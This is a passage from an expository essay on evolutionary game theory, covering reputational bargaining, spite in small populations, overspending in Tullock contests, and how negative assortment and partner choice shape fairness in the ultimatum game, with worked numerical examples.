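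When stubborn and rational players make different demands in Sanktjohanser's model, the stubborn ones ask for less. They have reason to be careful because they can't back down, and two stubborn players with incompatible demands get nothing. A rational player can always concede.

According to Sanktjohanser, Kambe (1999) assumed that players discover whether they are stubborn only after making their demands, and found the same division as Abreu and Gul. Compte and Jehiel (2002) gave players alternatives to a deal. When these are attractive enough, they determine the outcome, and rational players no longer imitate stubborn ones.

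*One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) considers bargaining in which it is uncertain how patient one player is. Again, a slight possibility of meeting players with fixed demands leads to almost immediate agreement, but allowing a slightly broader class of stubborn behaviour brings back substantial delay. The idea that people pretend to be stubborn therefore seems more reliable than any particular forecast of what split they will agree on or how long it will take.

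### Testing the pretence in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) implemented Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments. They introduced bargainers who made obstinate demands, which let the human participants build a reputation by copying them.

Participants did copy the obstinate demands, as the theory predicts, but some instead opened with a demand low enough to give the obstinate bargainers what they wanted. Embrey and colleagues call these people complementary types. They resemble the modest players in the example above, who accept 0.4 from the start and avoid the conflict. But a person in the laboratory might make a modest demand for other reasons, such as impatience or a dislike of arguing.

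The theory's quantitative predictions were less accurate. Participants made aggressive demands more often than predicted, and their conflicts lasted longer. This may be because they suspected more stubbornness than the experimenters had introduced, since some human participants might also refuse to give way. In the model, a higher chance of stubbornness doesn't lengthen the conflict between two equally placed players, because they become certain about each other sooner. But if each player privately overestimates how soon the other will concede, both will wait too long.

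Malik, Mihm and colleagues, in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, ran a similar experiment with bargainers who never backed down from a fixed position. Men were more likely than women to imitate these bargainers, but only when participants didn't know each other's gender. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs. The theory doesn't include gender, but in it a player's beliefs about an opponent can affect how long the player holds out, and knowing who the opponent is could change those beliefs.

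## Costly harm in small populations

In most of the models so far, stubborn or spiteful players gain because their opponents give way. Konrad and Morath's warring groups were an exception, since spite only had to improve a player's position relative to the others. In a small enough population, attacking a single rival can improve that relative position even if it lowers the attacker's own payoff.

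Suppose that one member of a population of *N* pays *c* to make another member lose *h*. The actor's payoff falls by *c*. The average payoff of the other *N* − 1 members falls by *h*/(*N* − 1), because only one of them bears the loss. The actor's standing relative to the others therefore improves if

*h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*

For example, suppose everyone starts with 20, and one member pays 2 to make another lose 10.

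| Payoff afterwards | Population of 5 | Population of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 18 | 18 |
| Victim | 10 | 10 |
| Each bystander | 20 | 20 |
| Average of everyone except the actor | 17.5 | 18.9 |

Selection favours the act in the population of five but not in the population of ten. The bystanders do best in both, since they lose nothing. But if the actor is the only spiteful member, selection depends on whether it does better than the average peaceful member, counting both the victim and the bystanders.

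The same condition determines whether spite lasts once everyone has adopted it. If all five members each harm another at random, each gives up 2 to attack and can expect to lose 10 from being attacked, which leaves 8 of the original 20. A member who stopped attacking would save 2 and could expect 10, but the other four could then expect 10.5 each, because together they would suffer one attack fewer. The peaceful member would have less than the others, so spite can persist even though it destroys 60 per cent of what everyone had.

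The replicator dynamic leaves this effect out, because it assumes a population so large that one member's action doesn't change the average.

### From Hamilton to Schaffer

Biologists first reached this idea through genetics. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a social trait spreads if −*C* + *RB* > 0, where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the effect on the recipient and *R* is their relatedness. *R* is positive if the recipient is more likely than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes, and negative if less likely. When *R* is negative, harming the recipient (a negative *B*) makes *RB* positive, which helps the trait spread.

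*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) explains how Hamilton applied this to small populations in 1970. He measured relatedness against the whole population, including the actor. The actor shares all its own genes, so including it raises the average and leaves everyone else below it. For example, if one member of a population of five carries a gene, the gene's average frequency is 0.2, but its frequency among the others is zero. Their relatedness to the carrier is (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or −1/4. In a population of *N*, it is −1/(*N* − 1), so an act that reduces the actor's fitness by *c* and the victim's by *h* spreads if *h*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*.

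In 1977, the biologist Jared Verner suggested that animals might defend larger territories than they need in order to keep others away from scarce resources. Stephen Rothstein replied that such a trait would spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations and could never be evolutionarily stable. In *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, Knowlton and Parker (1979) answered with a mathematical model showing that this kind of spite can be stable, but that there will be little of it in a large population.

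Patel and colleagues analyse a version of their model in which each extra unit of territory reduces the owner's offspring by a fraction *a*. The extra territory helps the owner only by leaving less room for others to breed, so the owner's offspring face less competition. At the stable territory size, 1/(*aN*), each owner gives up a fraction 1/*N* of the offspring it could have had. This is a tenth in a population of 10 and a thousandth in a population of 1,000.

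In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) generalised the idea by adapting Maynard Smith's definition of evolutionary stability. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, explains that a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense if any single player who departs from it earns less than the players who keep to it, including any effect the departure has on their payoffs. A new strategy might therefore raise a player's own payoff but fail to spread because the others gained even more. Leininger notes that players in a stable population behave as if each were trying to beat the average payoff of the others.

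Behaviour can be much more aggressive in a small population. When firms met in pairs drawn from a large population, selection stopped at a moderate degree of spite, with an α of −1/3. If two such firms are the whole population, each does best relative to the other by producing 1/2, whatever the other does. The price then falls to zero and neither earns anything.

### Selfishness or spite?

Patel and colleagues accept that selection can favour indiscriminate harm in small populations, but they don't think biologists should call it spite. Suppose that the payoffs in the first example are numbers of offspring, and that the next generation has room for only as many adults as this one. In the population of five, 100 offspring would normally compete for five places, so each parent could expect one survivor. After the attack, there are only 88 offspring. The actor has 18 of them, fewer than before,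 but it can now expect slightly more survivors: 18 × 5/88, or about 1.02.

By this measure, the actor gains from the attack, so the act is selfish. In the population of ten, the actor can expect only 0.96 survivors, and selection works against the attack.

They argue that harming one competitor benefits all the others, including the actor. Hamilton's method counts the actor's share of this benefit as part of the effect on relatives. Patel and colleagues count it as a benefit to the actor and measure the victim's relatedness against the bystanders alone. If the actor chooses victims at random, they are on average as closely related to it as the bystanders are, so their relatedness by this measure is zero. Harming can then spread only if the actor gains from it. Strict spite requires the actor to direct harm at individuals less closely related to it than those who benefit.

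The biologist Daniel Krupp proposed classifying acts by their immediate effects, which would make large territories spiteful. Patel and colleagues prefer to classify acts by their total effects, since this separates harm that requires discrimination between relatives and others from harm that doesn't. Both methods give the same answer about whether a trait will spread, so the disagreement is mainly about words. The attack in the example is a spiteful act but not strict spite.

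Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, describe a case where strict spite can evolve. In their model, there are very many groups, each with *N* adults. A fraction *m* of the young move to other groups. Those with the harmful gene recognise immigrants and attack them, at a cost *C* to their own family's survival and a loss *D* to the victims' families. Only *N* of the young in each group then survive to breed. The gene spreads if

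*C*/*D* < (1 − *m*)² / (*N*(1 − (1 − *m*)²))

so it does best in small groups with little migration. The table applies their equations to an attack whose cost is 15 per cent of the harm it does. The percentages are rates of migration.

| Adults in each group | Attackers' family gains | Attackers' family loses, but relatives gain enough | Attacking dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 19% | 19% to 35% | Above 35% |
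| 10 | Never | Below 23% | Above 23% |
| 20 | Never | Below 13% | Above 13% |

An attack leaves more room for the young of the group, but the attackers' family gets only about 1/*N* of this benefit, and less if many of its young have left. In the middle column, the family's share no longer makes up for what it loses by attacking. The gene still spreads because the rest of the benefit goes to other families in the group, which often carry it too. Singling out immigrants matters here for the same reason as negative assortment: the harm falls mostly on types unlike the attackers.

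Lehmann and colleagues point out that these attacks are altruistic as well as spiteful. The number of survivors is fixed, so others gain whatever the attackers and victims lose.

### Rejecting a low offer

A responder in the ultimatum game who rejects an offer of *s* from a pie of 1 gives up *s* and costs the proposer 1 − *s*. In a population of *N*, this reduces the average payoff of everyone except the responder by (1 − *s*)/(*N* − 1). Rejection therefore improves the responder's relative position if

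(1 − *s*)/(*N* − 1) > *s*

Multiplying both sides by *N* − 1 and collecting the terms in *s* gives *s* < 1/*N*. With two players, the responder gains in relative terms by rejecting any offer below 0.5. With five players, the limit is 0.2, and with 100 it is 0.01.

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, asked whether a taste for punishing low offers could evolve this way. In their model, a proposer offers a responder either half the pie or a small share *s*. Each player plays everyone else twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Selfish players accept any offer and vengeful players reject the small one, but both types propose in the same way. Proposers can't tell which type they are facing, but they know how many of each there are and make whichever offer earns them more.

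Suppose there are eight players, two of them vengeful, and the small offer is 0.1. Everyone makes the small offer because most opponents will accept it. A vengeful proposer keeps 0.9 with six of the seven other players, while a selfish proposer does so with only five, because a vengeful player never faces itself. Across both roles, a vengeful player averages 0.771 per opponent and a selfish one 0.743, even though the selfish player also collects 0.1 as a responder. The vengeful type therefore spreads. Once five of the eight are vengeful, everyone offers half, so the two types earn the same because there are no small offers to reject.

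Huck and Oechssler prove that fair offers always prevail in the long run if the population size *N* is below 1/*s*, provided that types with higher material payoffs spread. In a larger population, the outcome depends on the starting point. Vengeful players can persist if there are enough of them at first to deter low offers, but low offers take over if most players start out selfish.

This result depends on proposers adjusting their offers, but not on responders having a visible commitment. When Huck and Oechssler instead let fixed combinations of offers and responses evolve, they got the opposite result. In a population where everyone makes fair offers and rejects low ones, players who would accept any offer do as well as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Players who make low offers can then enter and do better than the rest. The population ends up with low offers almost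 all the time.

Other simulations of the ultimatum game also find less spite in larger populations. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) reports this for two standard models of selection in finite populations and concludes that spite promotes fair behaviour while altruism inhibits it. In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite becomes rarer as the population grows, at least when selection is strong.

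Huck and Oechssler also extend their result to large populations divided into groups. Players deal only with their own group, which splits when it reaches a maximum size. If this size is below 1/*s* and mutations are very rare, almost all offers are fair in the long run, however large the whole population is.

The extension seems less secure than the result for a single small population, because Huck and Oechssler compare payoffs across all the groups. Suppose one vengeful player appears in a selfish group of eight. He averages 0.9 per opponent, more than the 0.871 averaged by the others in his group, but both earn less than players in peaceful groups, who average 1. The proof relies on fair groups being harder for mutations to disrupt than selfish ones, and it gives little indication of how long the change would take.

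### Overspending in contests

The effect of relative payoff is easy to measure in a contest where everyone pays and only one player wins, as when firms lobby for a monopoly. In a standard model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

Suppose four players compete for a prize of 100. If each spends *y*, a player who spends one more unit raises their own expected winnings by about 18.75/*y* and reduces each rival's by about 6.25/*y*. A selfish player stops when 18.75/*y* equals 1, so each spends 18.75. A player who wants to beat the average of the others also counts the rivals' average loss and stops when (18.75 + 6.25)/*y* equals 1, so each spends 25.

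Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) showed in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* that the higher amount is the stable one in Schaffer's sense. At the selfish level, the players spend 75 in total and each expects to gain 6.25. At the stable level, they spend the prize's full value and gain nothing on average.

A player who departs from either level shows why.

| Spending by the other three | Spending by the one who departs | That player's payoff | Payoff of each other player |
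|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75 | 25 | 5.77 | 4.33 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

In the first row, the player who spends more loses 0.48 compared with the selfish equilibrium, but each rival loses 1.92. In the second, the player who cuts back gains 1.25, but each rival gains 1.67. Imitators would therefore copy the players who spend more in both cases.

Total spending can even exceed the prize. In a more general version of the contest, the chances of winning depend on each player's spending raised to a power *r*, so a higher *r* gives a bigger advantage to whoever spends most. The stable total is *r* times the prize, however many players there are. With four players, the result of Hehenkamp and colleagues holds for values of *r* up to 4/3. At that limit, with a prize of 100, each player spends 33.3 and loses 8.3 on average.

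Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that people would keep imitating behaviour that loses them money. This is a good objection where players can stay out, since they would do better by spending nothing. It is weaker at *r* = 1, where players at the stable level of spending break even.

In his 2019 paper, Leininger questions whether players who spend more than the prize are overspending. He argues that in nature, whatever the winner takes comes at the losers' expense. If the three losers together had to provide the prize of 100, each would lose 33.3, so the difference between winning and losing would be 133.3. Selfish players competing over that difference would each spend 25 when *r* is 1, which is the stable amount, and even when *r* is 4/3 they would spend no more than 133.3 in total. This explains the behaviour, but when the prize comes from outside, as a government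 contract does, the players still spend more than they can win.

The extra spending also depends on the players being the whole population. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) gives a formula for the stable amount of spending when contestants are drawn at random from a larger pool. For four-player contests with a prize of 100 and *r* equal to 1, the formula gives the following:

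| Size of the pool | Spending by each player | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 23.4 | 94% |
| 10 | 20.8 | 83% |
| 100 | 18.9 | 76% |
| Unlimited | 18.75 | 75% |

In a pool of 100, a player who overspends still harms three rivals, but 96 players are unaffected, so the harm only slightly lowers the average payoff of the other 99 players.

Leininger also let preferences evolve instead of amounts of spending. In two-player contests, both approaches lead to the same behaviour at any given population size, with players putting a spiteful weight of 1/(*N* − 1) on the rival's payoff. This weight falls to zero in an unlimited population, even though the players know each other's preferences. With the two firms, by contrast, visible spite made a rival produce less. In an evenly matched contest, a small increase in one player's spending gives the other no reason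 to change theirs, so spite gains no advantage from the rival's reaction.

In an example from Leininger, a selfish player competes for a prize of 1 against a spiteful player, who cares only about the difference between their payoffs. The spiteful player spends 4/9 and earns 0.222, while the selfish player spends 2/9 and earns 0.111. Two selfish players would each earn 0.25. If the spiteful player and the selfish player are the whole population, evolution favours spite. In a large population, most selfish players meet each other and earn more than the spiteful newcomer.

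### Small rivalries in large populations

Real populations of only five or ten members are rare, and Patel and colleagues cite Hamilton's remark that they tend to die out. But *N* in these models is the number of individuals competing for the same places or rewards, which may be small even when the population is large.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 salespeople in offices of five. A salesperson who sabotages a colleague loses 2, and the colleague loses 10. If the company rewards those who do better than the average of their own office, the relevant *N* is 5 and sabotage improves the saboteur's standing, because it lowers the average of the other four by 2.5. If the company compares each person with all its salespeople, sabotage lowers the average of the others by only about 0.01, so the saboteur falls behind. The same distinction would apply to AI systems that developers select by rank.

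Male fig wasps are a possible example in nature. They fight over the females inside a fig, and the fighting is much more intense when there are fewer males. Biologists have suggested that this is spite. Patel and colleagues think that, unless the males can tell relatives from others, it is better described as extreme selfishness, because each male removes one of his own few competitors.

The economist John Morgan and the computer scientist Ken Steiglitz added local comparison to the replicator dynamic in 2003. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes their version, in which a strategy spreads according to how much its users earn compared with the opponents they have just met. Selection then favours an act that lowers the actor's payoff by *c* and the opponent's by *h* whenever *h* is greater than *c*, even in an unlimited population. Morgan and Steiglitz also allow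 intermediate cases, where selection subtracts only a fraction β of the opponent's payoff. The act is then favoured if β*h* is greater than *c*, so β has the same effect as 1/(*N* − 1) in a population of *N*. A β of 1/4, for example, favours as much spite as a population of five.

Local competition has this effect only if the individuals who can harm each other also compete with each other. If the five salespeople share an office but compete for promotion with the whole company, harming the colleague at the next desk mostly helps strangers. Dispersal causes the same problem in Lehmann and colleagues' model, because young that leave no longer benefit from the room their family's attacks have made.

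*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* found that people tended to compete more with members of their own group than with outsiders. This tendency was unrelated to how generous and trusting they were towards their own group, and some people were generous and trusting towards their group but also competed more with it. We would expect this finding if competition is local, but it doesn't show that relative payoff is the cause. People may also compete more with neighbours because they meet them more often or have more to quarrel about.

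## How spite depends on who meets whom

In a small population, an attacker gains on its rivals partly because it cannot attack itself. Spite can have a similar advantage in a much larger population if spiteful players meet each other less often than they would by chance, so that their attacks fall mostly on other types. Biologists call this kind of matching negative assortment.

Suppose a spiteful player pays *c* in every encounter to make the opponent lose *h*, while a peaceful player does nothing. Let *s* be the chance that a spiteful player's opponent is also spiteful, and *p* the chance that a peaceful player's opponent is spiteful. On average, spiteful players lose *c* + *sh* and peaceful players lose *ph*, so spite does better if

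(*p* − *s*)*h* > *c*

With random matching in a large population, peaceful and spiteful players are equally likely to meet a spiteful opponent (*p* equals *s*), so spite always does worse. If an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 and the victim's by 10, spite spreads only when *p* exceeds *s* by more than 0.2. For example, it would spread if 40 per cent of peaceful players' opponents were spiteful (*p* = 0.4) but only 15 per cent of spiteful players' opponents were (*s* = 0.15).

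This condition is Hamilton's rule with a benefit of −*h* and a relatedness of *s* − *p*, which is negative here. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) points out that relatedness in this rule doesn't have to involve family ties. It measures only the correlation between players' behaviour and that of the players they meet.

### Offering little and rejecting little

Forber and Smead applied this idea to a simple ultimatum game. Proposers offer either half the pie or a fixed smaller share, and responders either accept anything or reject the smaller share. This makes four strategies:

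- Selfish players offer little and accept anything.
- Spiteful players offer little and reject little.
- Easy-going players offer half and accept anything.
- Fair-minded players offer half and reject little.

If the smaller offer is 0.2 and everyone plays both roles equally often, the player on the left earns the following on average.

| Own type | Opponent is selfish | Opponent is spiteful | Opponent is easy-going | Opponent is fair-minded |
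|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Spiteful | 0.40 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Easy-going | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair-minded | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A spiteful player never earns more than a selfish one against the same opponent, so spite dies out under random matching. Suppose that half the population is selfish and half spiteful, and that everyone meets their own type with probability *q*. Under random matching, *q* is 0.5. Spiteful players earn 0.4(1 − *q*), while selfish players earn 0.5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so spite does better if *q* is below 0.375.

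In Forber and Smead's model, a player meets a different type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. Spite can invade a selfish population if *r* is greater than the amount a responder loses by rejecting a low offer divided by the amount the proposer loses. Here the responder loses 0.2 and the proposer loses 0.8, so *r* must be above 0.25. When the two types are equally common, this is the same as *q* being below 0.375.

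Spiteful players can't take over completely, because they earn nothing from each other, while an easy-going player among them earns 0.35. If *r* is 0.3, the population can settle at about 56 per cent spiteful and 44 per cent easy-going. Everyone then averages about 0.40, instead of the 0.50 they would earn if all were selfish, because rejections waste roughly a fifth of the pie.

Fair offers survive in this mixture because spite is less effective against them, since a responder who rejects an even split loses as much as the proposer does. Forber and Smead distinguish this spite from punishment. Among fair-minded players, the threat of rejection deters low offers, but in the spiteful mixture low offers and rejections are both common, and the same players make low offers and reject them.

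Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations for each degree of assortment, with a low offer of 0.1 and random starting populations. For this offer, spite can invade a selfish population once *r* exceeds 1/9. The last column comes from separate simulations with a mutation rate of one in 1,000.

| *r* | Runs ending all selfish | Runs ending easy-going and fair-minded | Runs ending spiteful and easy-going | Fair offers | Fair offers with mutation |
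|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 56% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% | 27% |

Fair offers are most common when assortment is just above the threshold. Stronger assortment makes them rarer because the mixture then contains a higher proportion of spiteful players, who all make low offers.

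Mutation makes spite more important. It keeps producing a few players who make low offers, and fair-minded players lose money by rejecting these offers. Easy-going players therefore become more common, and selfish players can then exploit them. Without enough negative assortment, every population ends up almost entirely selfish.

Matching similar players with each other made almost no difference in the ultimatum game. With positive assortment of up to 0.3, 71 to 73 per cent of runs still ended with everyone selfish. In Skyrms's Nash demand game, by contrast, a correlation of 0.2 led nearly every population to the even split. Greedy players in that game get nothing from each other, but two selfish players in the ultimatum game take turns exploiting each other and earn as much as two fair-minded ones.

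### Why spite has trouble getting started

Forber and Smead apply the same degree of assortment to every type, however rare, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. This assumption makes the first steps of an invasion look too easy. If one player in 100 is spiteful and *r* is 0.3, selfish players must have 30 per cent of their encounters with that player, who would have to bargain about 30 times as often as anyone else.

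If everyone bargains equally often, a few spiteful players can harm only a few selfish ones. Suppose the low offer is 0.2 and every spiteful player meets a selfish one, which is the strongest negative assortment possible. Spiteful players then earn 0.4. Most selfish players still meet each other and earn 0.5, so the average for selfish players falls below 0.4 only when spiteful players make up more than 20 per cent of the population.

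Spiteful players who recognise each other can concentrate the harm on other types even when players meet at random. Suppose they carry a visible sign and accept low offers from anyone else who has it. They earn 0.5 from each other and 0.4 from selfish players, who earn only 0.1 in those encounters. They too must exceed 20 per cent of the population to do better than selfish players. Once they have taken over, they accept all of each other's offers, so an observer would see only ordinary selfishness. A selfish newcomer without the sign would earn 0.1, but one who faked the sign would earn as much as everyone else.

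Small populations can cross such a threshold by chance. *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (Smead and Forber, 2019) simulates populations that vary in size and may die out, in which players can exchange signals before they act. Spite made extinction significantly more likely, but it could still evolve reliably. Players who used signals to decide whom to harm predominated under a wide range of conditions.

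Who meets whom can also change along with behaviour. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021), Fulker, Forber and colleagues let the network of interactions evolve alongside the players' strategies and found that this allows costly harm to emerge. They argue that earlier explanations based on negative assortment or negative relatedness miss important features. A fixed *r* can't represent a population in which an attack changes who the attacker meets next.

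### Prejudice as a way of choosing victims

*Prejudice driven spite* models a similar kind of discrimination. Each player offers either 0.1 or 0.5 and demands at least 0.1 or 0.5. Each is also either prejudiced or unprejudiced, which makes eight types. Unprejudiced players treat everyone alike. Prejudiced players favour each other by adding an amount *e* to a low offer and subtracting *e* from a high demand. They subtract *e* from a high offer and add *e* to a low demand when they meet unprejudiced players. The strength of the prejudice, *e*, is the same for all prejudiced players and lies between 0 and 0.4.

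When two prejudiced players are both spiteful, each offers 0.1 + *e* and demands 0.5 − *e*. They can agree only if *e* is at least 0.2, which is half the gap between the high and low offers. If *e* is 0.15, they offer 0.25, demand 0.35 and get nothing. If *e* is 0.25, they offer 0.35, demand 0.25 and always agree. Their spite then affects only unprejudiced players, to whom they still offer only 0.1 and from whom they still reject offers of 0.1.

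The paper's simulations used populations of 10, 20 and 100 players. With 100 players and strong selection, spite was rare when *e* was 0.15. When *e* was 0.25, about half the players were spiteful and nearly all were prejudiced. The jump in spite at *e* = 0.2 was sharper in larger populations. Under weak selection, about a quarter of players were spiteful at either value, which is what chance alone would produce. In further simulations, where each new strategy either took over or died out before the next appeared, spite stayed near zero below that threshold and reached about half above it.

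These figures measure how common spiteful strategies are, not how often bargains fail. Above the threshold, any two prejudiced players can agree, so few bargains should fail once nearly everyone is prejudiced. Those who make low offers earn the same from each other whether their demands are high or low, which helps explain why spiteful players make up only about half of the population.

The paper reports that spite didn't rise sharply when prejudiced players treated outsiders harshly but didn't favour each other. This makes sense if spite spreads only when spiteful players can avoid harming their own type.

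The paper compares the jump to a tipping point and warns that strong prejudice could suddenly produce spite in real societies. But its model allows only two basic offers and gives all prejudiced players the same *e*. If people varied in both respects, some pairs would reach agreement at lower levels of prejudice than others, so the change would probably be more gradual. The analysis of very large populations is also incomplete, because only 42 per cent of runs above the threshold ended with a single type, and the paper didn't examine the mixtures in the other runs.

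### When help is more valuable

*An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, another 2014 paper by Forber and Smead, found that making help more valuable can favour spite. In the model, as Heydon (2023) describes it in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, helpful players give a benefit *b* to everyone they meet and lose nothing by doing so. Spiteful players lose *a* by withholding it. A player who receives no help gets 1 instead of *b*.

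In a population of *N*, selection favours spite if

*b* > *a*(*N* − 1) + 1

Withholding help lowers the other player's payoff by *b* − 1, so the small-population condition applies again. The more valuable the help, the more harm it does to withhold it. With 25 players, if withholding help lowers a player's own payoff by 0.1, spite has the advantage when *b* is above 3.4. If *b* is 10 and 12 of the 25 are spiteful, spiteful players average 5.78 and helpful ones 5.50. Yet everyone would get 10 if all were helpful and only 0.9 if all were spiteful.

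Forber and Smead also found an effect that doesn't depend on who meets whom. As *b* grows, the payoff lost by acting spitefully becomes a smaller fraction of what everyone earns, so chance matters more than selection. When they removed the slight negative assortment that comes from a finite population, selection never favoured spite, but the proportion of populations that spite took over still approached one half as *b* increased.

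Heydon replies that the interactions may bring additional losses or gains. Two spiteful players might fight and each lose more, or two helpful players might achieve more together, for instance by hunting in pairs. The table uses Heydon's formulas to give the value of *b* above which spite has the advantage in a population of 100 with *a* equal to 0.1.

| Spiteful players | No additional effect | Two spiteful players each lose 1 more | Two helpful players each gain 1 more |
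|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 108.9 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 29.9 | 89.9 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 99 | 10.9 | 108.9 | 10.9 |

Fights between spiteful players limit how far spite can spread, but they don't stop the first spiteful player, who has no other spiteful player to fight. Gains from working together protect a population that is already helpful, but not a lone helpful player among spiteful ones. Heydon calls both of these partial solutions. Neither removes the effect of chance, so spite can still take over in about half of all populations when *b* is very large.

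### When a failed bargain lets a resource recover

Rejection can also spread without negative assortment if the same two players keep meeting. In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026), Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty consider a player who owns a natural resource and another who has the skill to harvest it. In each round, the owner offers 0.5 or 0.05 of the harvest, and the harvester demands one of the same two shares. They harvest the resource if they agree and leave it alone otherwise.

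The resource is plentiful when its stock is above a certain level. Otherwise it is depleted and yields a smaller harvest. Any harvest from a plentiful resource depletes it. A fast-growing resource then recovers by the next round whatever the players do, but a slow-growing one recovers only if they fail to agree.

Each player has four possible rules: always choose the high share, always choose the low share, copy the other player's latest choice, or do the opposite. Players can use different rules when the resource is plentiful and when it is depleted, so each role has 16 strategies. Owners and harvesters evolve as separate populations of 10 to 100 players. Patra and colleagues followed them for 100,000 generations, starting with low offers and low demands.

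With a fast-growing resource, fair agreements were common and there was little spite. With a slow-growing resource and a large population, spite became more common as players became more likely to meet again, peaked at intermediate probabilities and then declined slightly. Fairness fell to its lowest at those intermediate probabilities and then rose slightly. In small populations, chance largely hid these effects.

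When the resource grew slowly, players commonly reached fair agreements while it was plentiful, but made low offers and high demands when it was depleted. Bargains then failed, which let the resource recover until the next fair agreement depleted it again.

Patra and colleagues call the failed bargains spiteful because both players give up an immediate gain. But both may benefit in the end, in which case the act is spiteful but is not strict spite. Suppose a normal harvest is worth 1 and a depleted resource yields 0.2. If the players agree in every round, they have only 0.2 to share each time, so even an owner who keeps 95 per cent gets 0.19. If they fail to agree whenever the resource is depleted and split the harvest equally when it is plentiful, each gets 0.5 every other round, an average of 0.25. A failed bargain then works like leaving a field fallow, because giving up one harvest makes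 the next one larger.

### Choosing and leaving partners

In the models based on negative assortment, spiteful players need to keep meeting selfish ones. A selfish player earns 0.5 from another selfish player but only 0.1 from a spiteful one, so selfish players prefer to meet each other. Spiteful players also prefer selfish opponents, because they earn nothing from their own type. If both sides must agree to a match, selfish players will refuse spiteful ones and match with each other.

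In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) model players who choose their partners. A set of matches is stable only if no two players would both do better by pairing with each other. If two selfish players were each matched with a spiteful one, they could pair up instead and raise their earnings from 0.1 to 0.5. The spiteful players would then be left with each other.

Wang and Wu find that neither purely selfish preferences nor a simple concern for the pair's total payoff has to prevail. Players can do well, even when they can't see each other's preferences, if they value only interactions with their own type and try to maximise the pair's total payoff. Such players end up meeting each other, so partner choice produces positive assortment, whereas spite requires negative assortment.

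Their model assumes that changing partners takes no effort. In practice, people often can't choose their neighbours, or have only one buyer for their product. Selfish and spiteful players also make the same low offers, so a selfish player can't tell them apart until one rejects an offer. Heydon notes that helpful players could remove the advantage spite gets from negative assortment if they identified spiteful players accurately enough and avoided them.

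The freedom to opt out of a bargain gives less protection. If a selfish player walks away from a spiteful one and gets nothing, he loses the 0.1 he would have earned by staying. He also deprives the spiteful player of 0.4, so walking away would itself be spiteful. Opting out helps only if the alternative is worth more than 0.1. If both players could get 0.3 elsewhere, for example, selfish players would leave, and spiteful players would never do better than them.

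### Rejecting low offers without spite

David Rand, Corina Tarnita, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak argued in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous ultimatum game* (2013) that fairness can also evolve in this game without anyone gaining from the harm that rejection does. In their model, players tend to copy those who do well, but sometimes misjudge other people's payoffs and strategies. These mistakes keep the population varied, so proposers face some responders who demand a lot.

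Suppose responders' minimum demands are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An offer of *x* then succeeds with probability *x*, and the proposer earns *x*(1 − *x*) on average, which is highest when she offers half. Selection removes high demands only slowly when most offers are generous. Rejection harms the proposer, but fair offers can spread even if responders don't benefit from that harm.

Spite may contribute to fairness even where it isn't needed. According to *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, when selection is weak, adding easy-going players to a population of selfish and fair-minded ones gives the selfish an advantage, and adding spiteful players removes it. For example, when the low offer is 0.2 and selfish, easy-going and fair-minded players are equally common, selfish players have an average payoff of 0.467 and fair-minded ones 0.417. If spiteful players are equally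 common too, both average 0.375. So spite only restored the balance between selfishness and fairness. Fairness gained the advantage when the model also included both offers above one half and players who rejected any unequal offer.

The explanations make different predictions about who rejects low offers. In Forber and Smead's spiteful mixture, the players who reject low offers also make them, while the players who offer half accept anything. The same 2017 paper cites experiments that compared people's rejections with their behaviour in other games, and concludes that spite is a possible motive for rejection alongside a preference for fairness. But this evidence doesn't show that people with such motives meet each other less often than they would by chance, which negative assortment requires.

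## Extortion and slow adaptation in repeated dealings

When the same two players deal with each other many times, one can make a tough demand without naming a share, by following a fixed rule for responding to the other's last move. The rule determines how they divide the gains. If she never changes it, she is as committed as Ellingsen's player who always demanded 0.8.

The usual setting for this idea is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

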